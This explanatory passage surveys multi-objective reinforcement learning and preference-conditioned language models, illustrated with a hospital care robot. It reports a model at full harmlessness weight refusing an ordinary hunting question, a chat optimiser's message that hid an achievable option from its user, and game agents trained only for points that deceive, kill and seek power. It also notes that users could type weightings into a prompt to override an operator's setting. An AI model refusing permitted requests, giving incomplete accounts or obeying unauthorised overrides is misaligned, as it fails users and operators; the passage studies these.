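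Yang and colleagues tested envelope Q-learning on a tree with 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. They scored how completely and accurately each method found the best fruits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 and the simpler method 0.914. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, envelope Q-learning's average utility was about twice the simpler method's, though it varied widely between runs.

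They had designed the tree so that every fruit was best under some set of weights, and they also used a version of Deep Sea Treasure without concave parts. Envelope Q-learning came last on the concave version that Röpke and colleagues used. If a nurse controlled it with a slider, no weight she chose would get a5 from an accurately trained network.

### Pareto Conditioned Networks

Operators can also specify, instead of weights, the result they want. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) trained a network that takes as input the current state, the value vector the agent should achieve by the end of the run, and the number of steps left. The network scores each action by how likely it is to lead to the requested result.

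Training is a form of classification. For each step of a finished run, the algorithm records the state, the total reward that followed, the number of steps left and the action the agent took. The network learns to predict the action from the other three. Even a bad run is useful, because it shows how to get that result.

To find better results, the algorithm takes one of the best runs so far, raises the target for one objective by a random amount and runs the network with the new target. It adds the new run to the training data and removes runs that are far from the best results or too similar to others.

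For a month on the ward, the nurse might request totals of 20 for compliance and 18 for autonomy. After an evening of explaining (a5), the remaining targets fall to 19.4 and 17.3. Since the method doesn't use a weighted sum, it can also reach policies in concave parts of the front. Reymond and colleagues report that the method was the only one of three to find all ten points in Deep Sea Treasure.

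However, the nurse has to request an achievable result. If she asked for 30 on both objectives, the network would still output an action every evening, even though no policy could achieve that result. She could avoid this problem by choosing from results the agent has already achieved.

Röpke and colleagues say the method is designed for environments where chance plays no role. If a patient happened to take a pill after a rude reminder, the training data would link rudeness with compliance, even if the patient would have taken it anyway. Patients' reactions are hard to predict, so this is a serious limitation for a care robot.

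### Hypervolume and expected utility

Researchers compare algorithms by reducing each set of policies to a number. The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates above a chosen reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), the five actions on the ward have a hypervolume of

$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.15 \times 0.4 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.645.$$

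The terms come from a2, a5, a4 and a3, in that order. Insisting (a1) adds nothing because its autonomy score is 0. OLS returns a1 and a2, which together have a hypervolume of 0.5, or 78% of the total. If the reference point is (−1, −1) instead, their hypervolume is 3.5 and the total is 3.645, so the same two actions account for 96% of the total.

A set of policies can therefore have a high hypervolume even when most of the options are missing. In experiments by Reymond and colleagues, one method found only the two ends of the front in Deep Sea Treasure, yet its hypervolume was 98% of their own method's.

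Expected utility measures how well the set serves people with different preferences. It is the average, over a range of utility functions, of the utility of the best policy in the set:

$$\text{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi \in S} u\big(\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

For example, take three equally likely operators who use weighted sums with compliance weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The best scores available to them are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.8, which average 0.817. Removing a3, a4 and a5 doesn't change this average, because none of the three operators would pick them. But if all operators judged actions by the lower of the two numbers, removing those three would reduce expected utility from 0.6 to 0.5.

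The result depends on whose preferences the researchers include, and they usually draw weights at random instead of asking operators. An average can hide a large loss for a few people, so Röpke and colleagues also measured the largest loss for any of their sampled utility functions, compared with the best known front. That figure is more useful to an operator with unusual priorities, provided the sample includes priorities like hers.

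### Results from 2026

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses a single network to try to cover the front more evenly. The method starts from an ideal point with the best possible score on every objective. For each set of weights, the network is trained to find a policy that minimizes a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall from that point.

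On the ward, with equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1), a5 is the best of the five actions under the unsmoothed rule. But the method allows random policies, and a robot that insists with one patient in three and leaves the rest alone does better than a5, averaging (0.667, 0.667). Operators who reject such mixtures would need a different method.

Kubo and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, each set of positive weights leads to one result, and that small changes in the weights produce only small changes in the result, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. A slider with this property would be much easier to use than one that jumps from always leaving to always insisting. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in larger problems.

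They compared two versions of their method with four others on eight standard tasks in which the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Each method had two million steps of training per task, and they repeated the training eight times. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Kubo and colleagues, full version | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| Kubo and colleagues, simpler version | 3.00 | 3.50 |
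| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

The lead on hypervolume is clear. On expected utility, the margins of error are around 0.5 or more, so the differences could be due to chance. Ranks also don't measure how much better one method is than another. In eight robot-control tasks, the simpler version tied for first on hypervolume among methods that learn without a model of the environment, and came a close second on expected utility.

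*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trains a network on recorded runs of simulated robots, so the agent doesn't have to experiment during training. The researchers removed 30% of the recordings to test whether the network could handle trade-offs it had not seen. On expert recordings of six tasks, the network had a higher hypervolume than MODULI, the strongest earlier method, in 11 of 12 tests.

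The median gain in hypervolume over all 36 comparisons was only 0.98%, while sparsity, which measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, improved by 29.44%. The smaller gaps may matter more to an operator than the gain in hypervolume, because they make her more likely to find an option close to the one she wants. But the network learns from recordings, and the researchers note that the quality of those recordings limits how good its policies can be.

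### How many objectives current methods handle

Vamplew and colleagues observed that most research uses two to four objectives, and recent experiments still fit that range. IPRO's tests used two, three and four objectives. Of the six robot tasks with recorded data, five had two objectives and one had three. *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) used two, efficiency and safety, for a robot that converts a command such as "Open the drawer carefully" into weights of 0.3 and 0.7. This is a small sample, but it gives no sign that larger numbers have become normal.

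Some methods can handle more objectives. Envelope Q-learning handled the six nutrients in the fruit tree, and Reymond and colleagues tested their networks with up to nine objectives. However, the nine-objective tests used an artificial grid where each objective was the number of steps in one direction. The grid was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the true front. Real objectives, such as noise and patients' autonomy, are much harder to model and measure.

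A guarantee of full coverage quickly becomes expensive. If the range of each of *d* objectives is ten times the tolerance, IPRO needs at most

$$10^d - 9^d$$

searches. This is 19 for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. For the ten objectives in the theory of human values that Vamplew and colleagues mention, it is about 6.5 billion, and each search may require training a policy. This is a worst case, and many problems will need far fewer searches. Preference-conditioned networks avoid separate searches by generalising from the trade-offs they have practised, but they don't provide a bound on what is missing. A hospital with ten objectives could train such a network today, but it would have no practical way to check that the nurse's menu was complete.

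## Language models whose trade-off is set at run time

A care robot that answers patients' questions would need a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Suppose a patient asks what happens if he stops taking his blood thinner. A full answer is more helpful than a cautious one, but it might encourage him to stop. With a preference-conditioned language model, a nurse could choose a different balance between helpfulness and caution for each patient without retraining the model.

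### Separate reward models

In ordinary RLHF, one reward model scores each reply. To make the balance adjustable, designers train a separate reward model for each aim, so each reply gets a vector of scores. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and a cautious one scores 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, the cautious answer wins by 0.60 to 0.55. A pharmacist who puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness would prefer the full answer, by 0.69 to 0.52. If the designer blends the two rewards equally before training, the pharmacist gets the cautious answer too.

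*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) shares two of Hayes and colleagues' objections to fixing trade-offs before training: engineers end up responsible for the trade-offs, and the model is harder to explain. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that a single score can't show whether a model stayed safe by being useless or was useful by breaking a firm rule. They collected 364 replies from four models to 91 artificial prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between people or missing information. Only 13.7% of the replies handled the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. They built the prompts to demonstrate a gap in evaluation, so the figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

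Separate rewards don't give anyone a choice if training still produces a single compromise. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses separate rewards for aims such as harmlessness, humour and length, and is designed to avoid setting weights by hand. In its simplest form, the algorithm measures how much better than expected a reply is on each aim, counts any shortfall as zero, and reinforces the reply by the smallest of these amounts. A reply that is 0.3 better than expected on harmlessness and 0.1 better on humour is reinforced by 0.1, while one that is funnier but more harmful than expected is not reinforced. An operator who wants more humour than this formula allows would need a different model.

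### Averaging the weights of two models

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, was an early way to leave the choice until after training. It starts from one trained model and makes a copy for each reward. Each copy then trains on its own reward alone. To get a particular trade-off, a program averages the copies' parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}},$$

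where λ is the share given to the helpful copy. Real models have billions of parameters, but two are enough for an example. If the helpful copy is (1.0, 0.2), the harmless copy is (0.2, 0.8) and λ is 0.7, the merged model is

$$0.7 \times (1.0,\ 0.2) + 0.3 \times (0.2,\ 0.8) = (0.76,\ 0.38).$$

Suppose a model's score on each aim is 1 minus its squared distance from the copy trained for that aim. The two copies are 1 apart, so each scores 1 on its own aim and 0 on the other. The merged model is 0.3 from the helpful copy and 0.7 from the harmless one, so it scores 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness. Picking a copy at random for each reply, with a 70% chance of the helpful one and a 30% chance of the harmless one, would average only 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The middle options are therefore better than a mixture of the extremes, which is the opposite of what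 happened with the care robot's five actions.

This result depends on the made-up scores. In general, the method needs the merged model's score on every aim to be at least the weighted average of the copies' scores. Rame and colleagues prove that this condition approximately holds when the scores have roughly the shape used here, which is plausible when the copies stay close together. The condition fails for models trained from scratch, because they lack the earlier general training that keeps the copies from drifting apart.

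They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using one reward for complete summaries and another for factually accurate ones. They compared it with training a separate model for every weighting, and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging needed only two training runs and came close to the separate models, scoring 0.367 against their 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against their 1.186 on Reddit posts. In most of their other text tasks, however, the reward models all judged whether a reply was adequate and differed mainly in design, so those tests provide little evidence about conflicts between aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

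The method requires only one training run per objective, so Vamplew and colleagues cite it as an example of what multi-objective learning may need to handle many objectives.

### Writing the trade-off into the prompt

Other methods train a single model on many trade-offs. Conditional Language Policy (2024) keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them according to the desired weights on the objectives. Unlike Rewarded Soups, it varies these weights during training. The paper demonstrates the method on three qualities of text summaries.

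Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts a target score for each aim in the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. The model learns from example replies labelled with the scores they earned, much as a Pareto Conditioned Network learns from finished runs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that someone has to translate a preference into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward.

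MAESTRO, the method in that October 2026 study, avoids this by writing the weights into the prompt. A prompt might begin with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a short description of each aim. During training, the model writes a reply, the reward models score it, and the algorithm reinforces it according to the sum of the scores, weighted by those percentages.

The study's main question is which percentages the model should practise. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, but the best choice varied with the aims. Of three fixed distributions, the one that concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, and worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO instead adjusts the distribution as training proceeds. It has a parameter α for each aim, and larger values make weightings that favour that aim more common. After each small batch of replies, the algorithm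 updates it:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \, e^{-\eta g_i},$$

where *g* estimates how much the average weighted score would rise if α increased, and η sets the size of the step. The distribution therefore moves towards the weightings where the model currently does worst. For this step, the algorithm compares scores within the batch instead of using raw rewards, so an aim with larger numbers doesn't dominate.

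The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, and tried 11 weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. They compared MAESTRO with Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and two other methods. Bone Soups averages copies that have each trained on an uneven blend of rewards, and Panacea builds the weights into extra parameters inside the model. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Method | Hypervolume | Score at the worst-served weighting | GPU hours |
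|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 weightings took about 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO had a large lead on the worst-case score and also led for humour and helpfulness. But on the trade-off between short and faithful summaries, its hypervolume of 1.478 was practically the same as Bone Soups' 1.470, and its worst-case score was lower.

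Some of the gaps may reflect how well the researchers set up the competing methods. They had to rebuild Panacea, and they also rebuilt MO-ODPO. In their tests, MO-ODPO gave nearly the same replies at every weighting, but it had produced a wide range in its original study, which used a larger model and longer training. MAESTRO stayed ahead when the researchers rescored the same replies with reward models not used in training. Rewards-in-Context did much worse under the new scores, which suggests that it had overfitted to the reward models used in training.

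For example, when asked which animals a person can hunt for fun, the model with all the weight on helpfulness listed deer, ducks, rabbits and others. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Few operators would want a refusal to such an ordinary question, so this last setting may be of little practical use.

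Average scores could also mislead an operator about the middle of the scale. The fronts show averages over many replies, so a model that refuses half of all questions and answers the rest without any caution could score respectably on both aims. The hunting example doesn't show this pattern, but it is only one question. An operator would need to read a sample of replies at each setting to check for it.

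### Pareto ranking for tool-using agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each tool call takes time and money, so accuracy can conflict with efficiency. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParetoPO, a training method for this problem.

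In its first stage, ParetoPO uses a weighted sum of the two rewards and amplifies it when new results enlarge the hypervolume. In the second, it ranks several attempts at the same problem by dominance. Suppose there are four attempts, and one unnecessary tool call lowers the efficiency score from 1 to 0.6:

| Attempt | (accuracy, efficiency) | Rank | Training score, accuracy weight 0.6 | Training score, accuracy weight 0.2 |
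|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no extra call | (1, 1) | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Correct, one extra call | (1, 0.6) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, no extra call | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, one extra call | (0, 0.6) | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rank sets the basic score, and the weights adjust it by at most half a point either way, so they can never raise an attempt above one with a better rank. They do determine which of the two middle attempts scores higher, and at an accuracy weight of 0.2 it is the wrong answer.

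Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and on questions that require searching for facts. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 80.0% right with 0.9 tool calls per problem. A method that rewarded only accuracy got 77.8% with 2.1 calls, and one that also rewarded efficiency got 74.0% with 1.3. On Natural Questions, a search task, a 7-billion-parameter model got 50.1% right with 0.9 calls per question. The best alternative got 44.4% with 1.0.

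ParetoPO was better on both aims in these comparisons, so the earlier agents had been wasting tool calls and not making a real trade-off. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and make it harder to learn which steps helped. A real trade-off appears when they change the weights. These are the results for the smaller model on MATH500:

| Weights (accuracy, efficiency) | Correct answers | Tool calls per problem |
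|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 78.2% | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 80.0% | 0.9 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 78.7% | 1.1 |

The second-to-last row is better on both measures than the last row, which an operator who cares most about accuracy might ask for. The difference in accuracy is six or seven problems out of 500, so it could be due to chance. Even so, the table is more useful to her than the weights alone. She can't move between rows at run time, because each one is a separately trained agent. To give her that choice, a designer would have to keep all five agents or train a conditioned model.

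### Adjusting each choice at run time

An operator can also set the trade-off by combining the outputs of trained models, without changing the models. Multi-Objective Decoding (2024) runs a specialised language model for each aim and mixes their probabilities for the next piece of text, using weights the operator sets. All the models have to run at every step, so replies take more computation.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, applied a similar idea to agents that play text-based adventure games. These agents choose from a list of actions instead of writing their own text. They first learn to collect as many game points as possible. Separate classifiers, trained on other games, then estimate whether each action involves a harm such as killing or deception. At run time, the method mixes the two sets of probabilities:

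$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{game}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{ethics}}(a).$$

In one scene, the player can snap a wounded man's neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the game-playing agent would kill him with probability 0.9 and the classifier's probability for that action is 0.1. The chance of killing is then 0.5 when α is 0.5, and still 0.26 when α is 0.8. The formula is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin in every scene to decide which set of probabilities to follow, so it can make a harm less likely but can't rule it out.

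Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 games with labels for unethical actions. They compared it with an agent that had received penalties for harmful actions during training. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and an agent that acts at random scores 100 for both violations and power-seeking:

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
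|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Adjusted at run time, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Adjusted at run time, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Penalised during training | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method leads to more ethical behaviour than training with penalties. The totals support this, but only by a small margin. With α at 0.5, their agent loses almost half its points and commits about as many violations as a random player. The agent trained with penalties commits slightly more violations but keeps 93% of its points.

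The method is more convincing when an operator wants to prevent one particular harm. With α at 1 and killing as the target, the agent's score for killing fell from 162 to 50, compared with 102 for the penalised agent. The operator can also change the target without retraining. However, the same control can be set to increase harm. When the researchers did this, the penalised agent's levels of deception and killing rose close to those of the agent trained only for points.

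### Side effects on other qualities

An operator who reduces one harm may increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that, in the games, agents that scored lower for killing and physical harm tended to score higher for deception and spying. They think this is because many scenes offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a violent one. Other harms, such as killing and stealing, rose and fell together.

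In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured side effects when language models rewrote texts. They scored the texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each of 2,048 requests asked for changes to three of these qualities, such as "slightly more formal" or "much shorter", and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

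Suppose an editor wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no longer than before. The model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 longer. It has fallen short by a quarter of the requested change, which the researchers call miscalibration. They measure side effects by dividing the unwanted movement by the total movement:

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

The best model tested, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median of 0.718, which means that it typically changed the text about as much in unwanted ways as in the intended one. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but their side effects remained large.

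Telling the models not to change anything else didn't help much. Generating many versions and keeping the closest one helped more, but took far more computing. Training the models directly to reduce the error worked about as well as choosing the best of 128 versions when only difficulty and formality counted, but side effects remained. Chang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better. They also gave the models ordinary instructions, whereas MAESTRO learns to follow percentages.

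MAESTRO could still have side effects that don't show up in its scores. For example, its reward for humour comes from a classifier that favours short, casual replies over long explanations. An operator who raises humour may therefore get answers that are shorter but not much funnier, and her patients may miss a warning that a longer answer would have included. On a front of humour against helpfulness, this loss would appear only as lower helpfulness.

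*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader check. It compares adjusted and unadjusted models on the same prompts, at several strengths of adjustment, and measures language quality, ability at other tasks, and safety and reliability. A hospital could use this comparison to see what else the adjustment changes before giving nurses the control.

### Who holds the setting

The methods in this section are research prototypes. The experiments used benchmarks and automatic scores, and the researchers chose the settings themselves. In a product, the method would affect who could control the trade-off. Averaging parameters requires access to the model's files, so the developer or a business that runs its own copy would usually do it. Policy shaping requires control of the software that picks the agent's actions.

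Putting the percentages in the prompt lets more people change them. A business that builds a chatbot on a developer's model can usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its customers don't see. The business could fix the percentages there for everyone or offer customers a slider. Customers could also try typing their own percentages, and a model trained to follow percentages in its prompt might follow those too. The developer would need to prevent this if only the business is supposed to control the setting.

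Users can already ask an ordinary chatbot to be more cautious or more playful, but such requests may have less effect than a trained setting. In one test, MAESTRO trained a model on one pair of aims and then gave it percentages for another pair. The model's replies covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the base model without this training, given the same prompts.

The developer still has to decide what range of weights the operator can choose from. MAESTRO accepts a weight of zero on harmlessness, and at that weight training gives the model no credit for refusing a dangerous request. Raising the minimum to 30% would help, but a large enough gain in helpfulness could still outweigh the harm. Bao and colleagues argue that firm limits on safety, legality and privacy should come first, and that other aims should be traded off only within those limits.

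On the ward, the person typing is often not the operator. The patient asks about his blood thinner, but the nurse is responsible for how cautiously the robot answers. Because the information concerns the patient's own treatment, the hospital has to decide whether he may change the percentages if they are in the prompt.

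## Learning the operator's preferences by asking and observing

A nurse who sets a robot's answers to 70% harmless has to know what that setting will do in practice. Most people can't express a trade-off as a number, and few have time to look through dozens of policies instead. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) argue in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that people can easily say which of two outcomes they prefer. A system could learn the trade-off by collecting such judgments or watching how people react.

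The system can use the information it collects from the operator in two ways. In steering, the operator's answers direct the search, and she decides which result to accept. In inference, the system models what she wants and selects the policy that does best under that model, so she may never see the alternatives. A careless answer leads to an extra round in steering, but in inference it can change how the agent behaves without her noticing.

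### Steering a route search

*Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (Speziali, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method for people with limited mobility in Amsterdam. The shortest route may be too narrow for them or cross too many roads, and they differ in what they can manage. The city and its research partners interviewed people with limited mobility and checked the interface design with users. The interviews showed that users would not go through more than a couple of rounds and would often take a satisfactory route.

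The method, PG-IPRO, lets the traveller guide IPRO, the algorithm that repeatedly sets limits and searches for an option that beats them. Each round has four steps:

1. The traveller looks at a route and names something to improve, such as the number of crossings, or something she would allow to get worse.
2. The program chooses limits for the next search that guarantee an improvement on that objective. In the experiments, it aimed about halfway between the current route and the best possible one for that objective, to avoid tiny steps.
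3. It searches for one non-dominated route within those limits.
4. The traveller compares the new route with her favourite so far and keeps the one she prefers.

The rounds end when she is satisfied or when no route can improve what she asked for.

One test trip, in the Osdorp-Midden district, has seven non-dominated routes. Suppose a traveller starts with the shortest, which is 568 metres with eight crossings, and asks for fewer crossings. The program might offer 703 metres with four crossings, which she prefers. She asks for fewer still and gets 928 metres with three. She decides that avoiding one more crossing isn't worth another 225 metres, and takes the 703-metre route. She has made her choice after looking at three of the seven routes, without stating a weight.

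Speziali and colleagues compared PG-IPRO with a method that first computes every non-dominated option, then asks the user to make the comparisons that reveal most about their utility function. They simulated 300 users choosing from artificial sets of 30 options, and 50 users planning the Osdorp-Midden trip. PG-IPRO found better options in the first few rounds, but the other method then caught up. On the Amsterdam trip, the other method needed 70 seconds to compute all the routes before asking its first question, while PG-IPRO took 4.7 seconds on average to find a route.

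Comparing the methods by number of rounds somewhat favours PG-IPRO, because its simulated users answered two questions per round (what to improve and which route was better) and the other method's users answered one. The simulated users were also far more consistent than people are likely to be. Real travellers helped shape the interface, but Speziali and colleagues have yet to test the algorithm with them.

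### Steering by conversation

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a program that lets operators steer a conventional optimiser in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into settings for the optimiser, such as weights, a priority order, target values or limits. The optimiser computes a solution, and the language model presents it and explains the settings. The operator can save the solution, reject it or ask for one that falls between two earlier solutions.

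In a sample conversation about delivery costs and times, the user first asks for a balance. The program gives both objectives equal weight and finds a plan that costs €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asks for around 30 minutes. The program sets 30 minutes as a target and finds a plan that averages 34 minutes and costs €25,000. This is too expensive, so the user asks for something in between. The program searches only between the two plans and finds one that averages 35 minutes and costs €14,000, which the user saves.

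The second reply shows how a program that takes directions from a user can start inferring what the user wants. A 30-minute plan existed, at €100,000. Ceyhan explains that the program did not return it because the user had earlier asked for balance. That was a sensible guess, but the program's message described a search for a time as close as possible to 30 minutes, so the user could not tell from it that 30 minutes was possible.

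To evaluate the program, Ceyhan had another language model play the operator and try to find a solution that scored high on a hidden formula. Ceyhan compared the program with two established methods: the reference-point method, in which the operator enters target values, and NIMBUS, in which she sorts the objectives into those that should improve, should stay the same or may worsen. The table shows averages over 30 runs of a packing problem with three objectives, where the hidden formula was a weighted sum. The shortfall is a percentage of the difference in score between the best and worst non-dominated solutions.

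| Method | Solutions reviewed | Runs that found the best solution | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 4.2% |
| ParetoChat, operator told to do at least 15 rounds | 10.9 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Reference point | 18.1 | 7 | 1.6% |
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 6.4% |

ParetoChat saved the operator a lot of reading and still found good solutions, though rarely the best one unless the operator persisted. Its average shortfall was largest when the hidden formula was non-linear, on all four types of problem. No people took part in these runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the operator's requests and interpreted them, which may have made misunderstandings rarer than they would be with a person.

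The company's live dispatch system assigns orders to couriers using fixed weights or priorities. Ceyhan ran ParetoChat on past orders to help choose those settings. In a session with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. The language model gave delay 80% of the weight, which led to a total delay of 288 minutes. The user then asked for less delay and for the minimum achievable, but got the same weights and result. When the user repeated the request, the weight on delay rose to 90% and the total delay fell to 285 minutes.

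The settings matched the request only after the user asked for lexicographic optimisation by name. The delay stayed at 285 minutes, and couriers' pickups became later. A user who knows which method to ask for has little need for a program that translates requests into settings. Ceyhan concludes that the program must show its settings and let users correct them.

Ceyhan also plans to infer staff preferences from the records of these sessions and supply them to the live system. Staff would steer the trade-offs themselves while exploring past orders, but the live system would then make new trade-offs based on the inferred preferences.

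### Learning weights from comparisons

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents an inference method that starts with demonstrations from several experts. For each expert, a program learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. The method turns what the program learns into a reward for behaving like that expert. The experts' rewards form a vector reward, and the designer can add a handwritten reward to it.

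The system then learns how to weight these rewards by asking a person to compare pairs of runs. It assumes that the person's answers are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{prefers } i \text{ to } j \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j}},$$

where **w** is the person's weights and **r** is the total reward vector of a run. If two runs score the same under her weights, her answer is a coin toss, and it becomes more predictable as the gap grows. After each answer, the system multiplies the probability of every candidate set of weights by the chance of that answer under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It trains the agent on the average weights and asks the next question.

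Suppose the care robot's system assigns equal probability to two weights that the nurse might put on compliance, 0.9 and 0.5. It shows her two recordings of ten evenings. In one, the robot keeps repeating its reminders (a4) and scores a total of 7.5 for compliance and 4 for autonomy. In the other, it explains the risk and asks once more (a5), and scores 6 for compliance and 7 for autonomy. She prefers the second.

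| Compliance weight | Probability before | Score for reminding | Score for explaining | Chance of her answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 7.15 | 6.10 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.75 | 6.50 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The size of the update depends on the scale of the rewards. With recordings of one evening, the probability of the lower weight would rise only to 0.52. With recordings of 30 evenings, it would rise to 0.96, although the nurse's preference would be the same. To make single answers less decisive, Peschl and colleagues divide the reward learned from each expert by the average total that an agent imitating that expert earns.

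The nurse's answer lowers the average compliance weight from 0.7 to 0.61, below the switching point of 2/3, so a robot using a weighted sum switches from insisting to leaving. But she said she liked explaining, which the robot still doesn't do, and said nothing about insisting or leaving. More questions would not help unless the system also considered utility functions other than weighted sums.

MORAL looks for pairs of runs where either choice would rule out many of the remaining weights. Peschl and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds, where simulated experts provided the demonstrations and a fixed rule chose between the runs. In one world, an agent could fight a fire or rescue six lost people. The rule chose the run with more people rescued and used firefighting to break ties. After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent rescued 5.76 people on average and scored 40 for firefighting. An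 agent that learned one scalar reward from 1,000 comparisons rescued 5.62 people and scored 12. However, this second agent had neither the demonstrations of rescuing nor the handwritten reward for firefighting that MORAL used, so the difference in the number of comparisons exaggerates MORAL's advantage.

The researchers also tested how wrong answers affect the agent, in a world where it delivers packages, helps people and cleans. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones made the agent's behaviour match the intended priorities much less closely. Even with 30% random answers, the questions MORAL chose worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that random noise only approximates human error. People may make the same mistake repeatedly, and asking more questions would not average that out.

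In another test, the answers always favoured the run that broke more vases, yet the agent broke fewer vases as training went on. The demonstrators had avoided vases in both sets of demonstrations, so no weighting of the two could reward breaking them. This limit protects against a malicious operator as long as every demonstrator behaves safely. It also means a well-meaning operator can't use comparisons to correct a bad habit that all the demonstrators share.

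### Learning the objectives themselves

Demonstrations are hard to get for some aims. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards from comparisons alone. The teachers have different priorities, such as speed or low energy use, and each has a separate reward model. LEMUR then trains a set of policies that balance the teachers' priorities differently, and the operator chooses one.

In four simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the true rewards. For each teacher, the researchers counted only the best of LEMUR's six policies, while MORAL produced only one, so the scoring favored LEMUR. Compared with another method that produced six policies, LEMUR had a clearly higher hypervolume on one task and a similar one on the other three. Scripted teachers answered 3,900 questions each by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies in one task.

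Adikari and colleagues also tried human feedback, acting as the teachers themselves. One teacher favoured fast movement and the other calm movement, and each compared 200 pairs of short videos in under 30 minutes. The resulting policies differed visibly. This shows that people can provide enough comparisons for a simple simulated task, but these teachers already knew the method well.

Mu and colleagues instead attach a set of weights to every comparison. On the ward, a question might be which of two evenings is better if autonomy counts for 70%. The answers can be used to train one model on many trade-offs, but people have to reason with weights, which they supposedly find hard to use. The method also records "equally good" and "can't tell" as the same answer.

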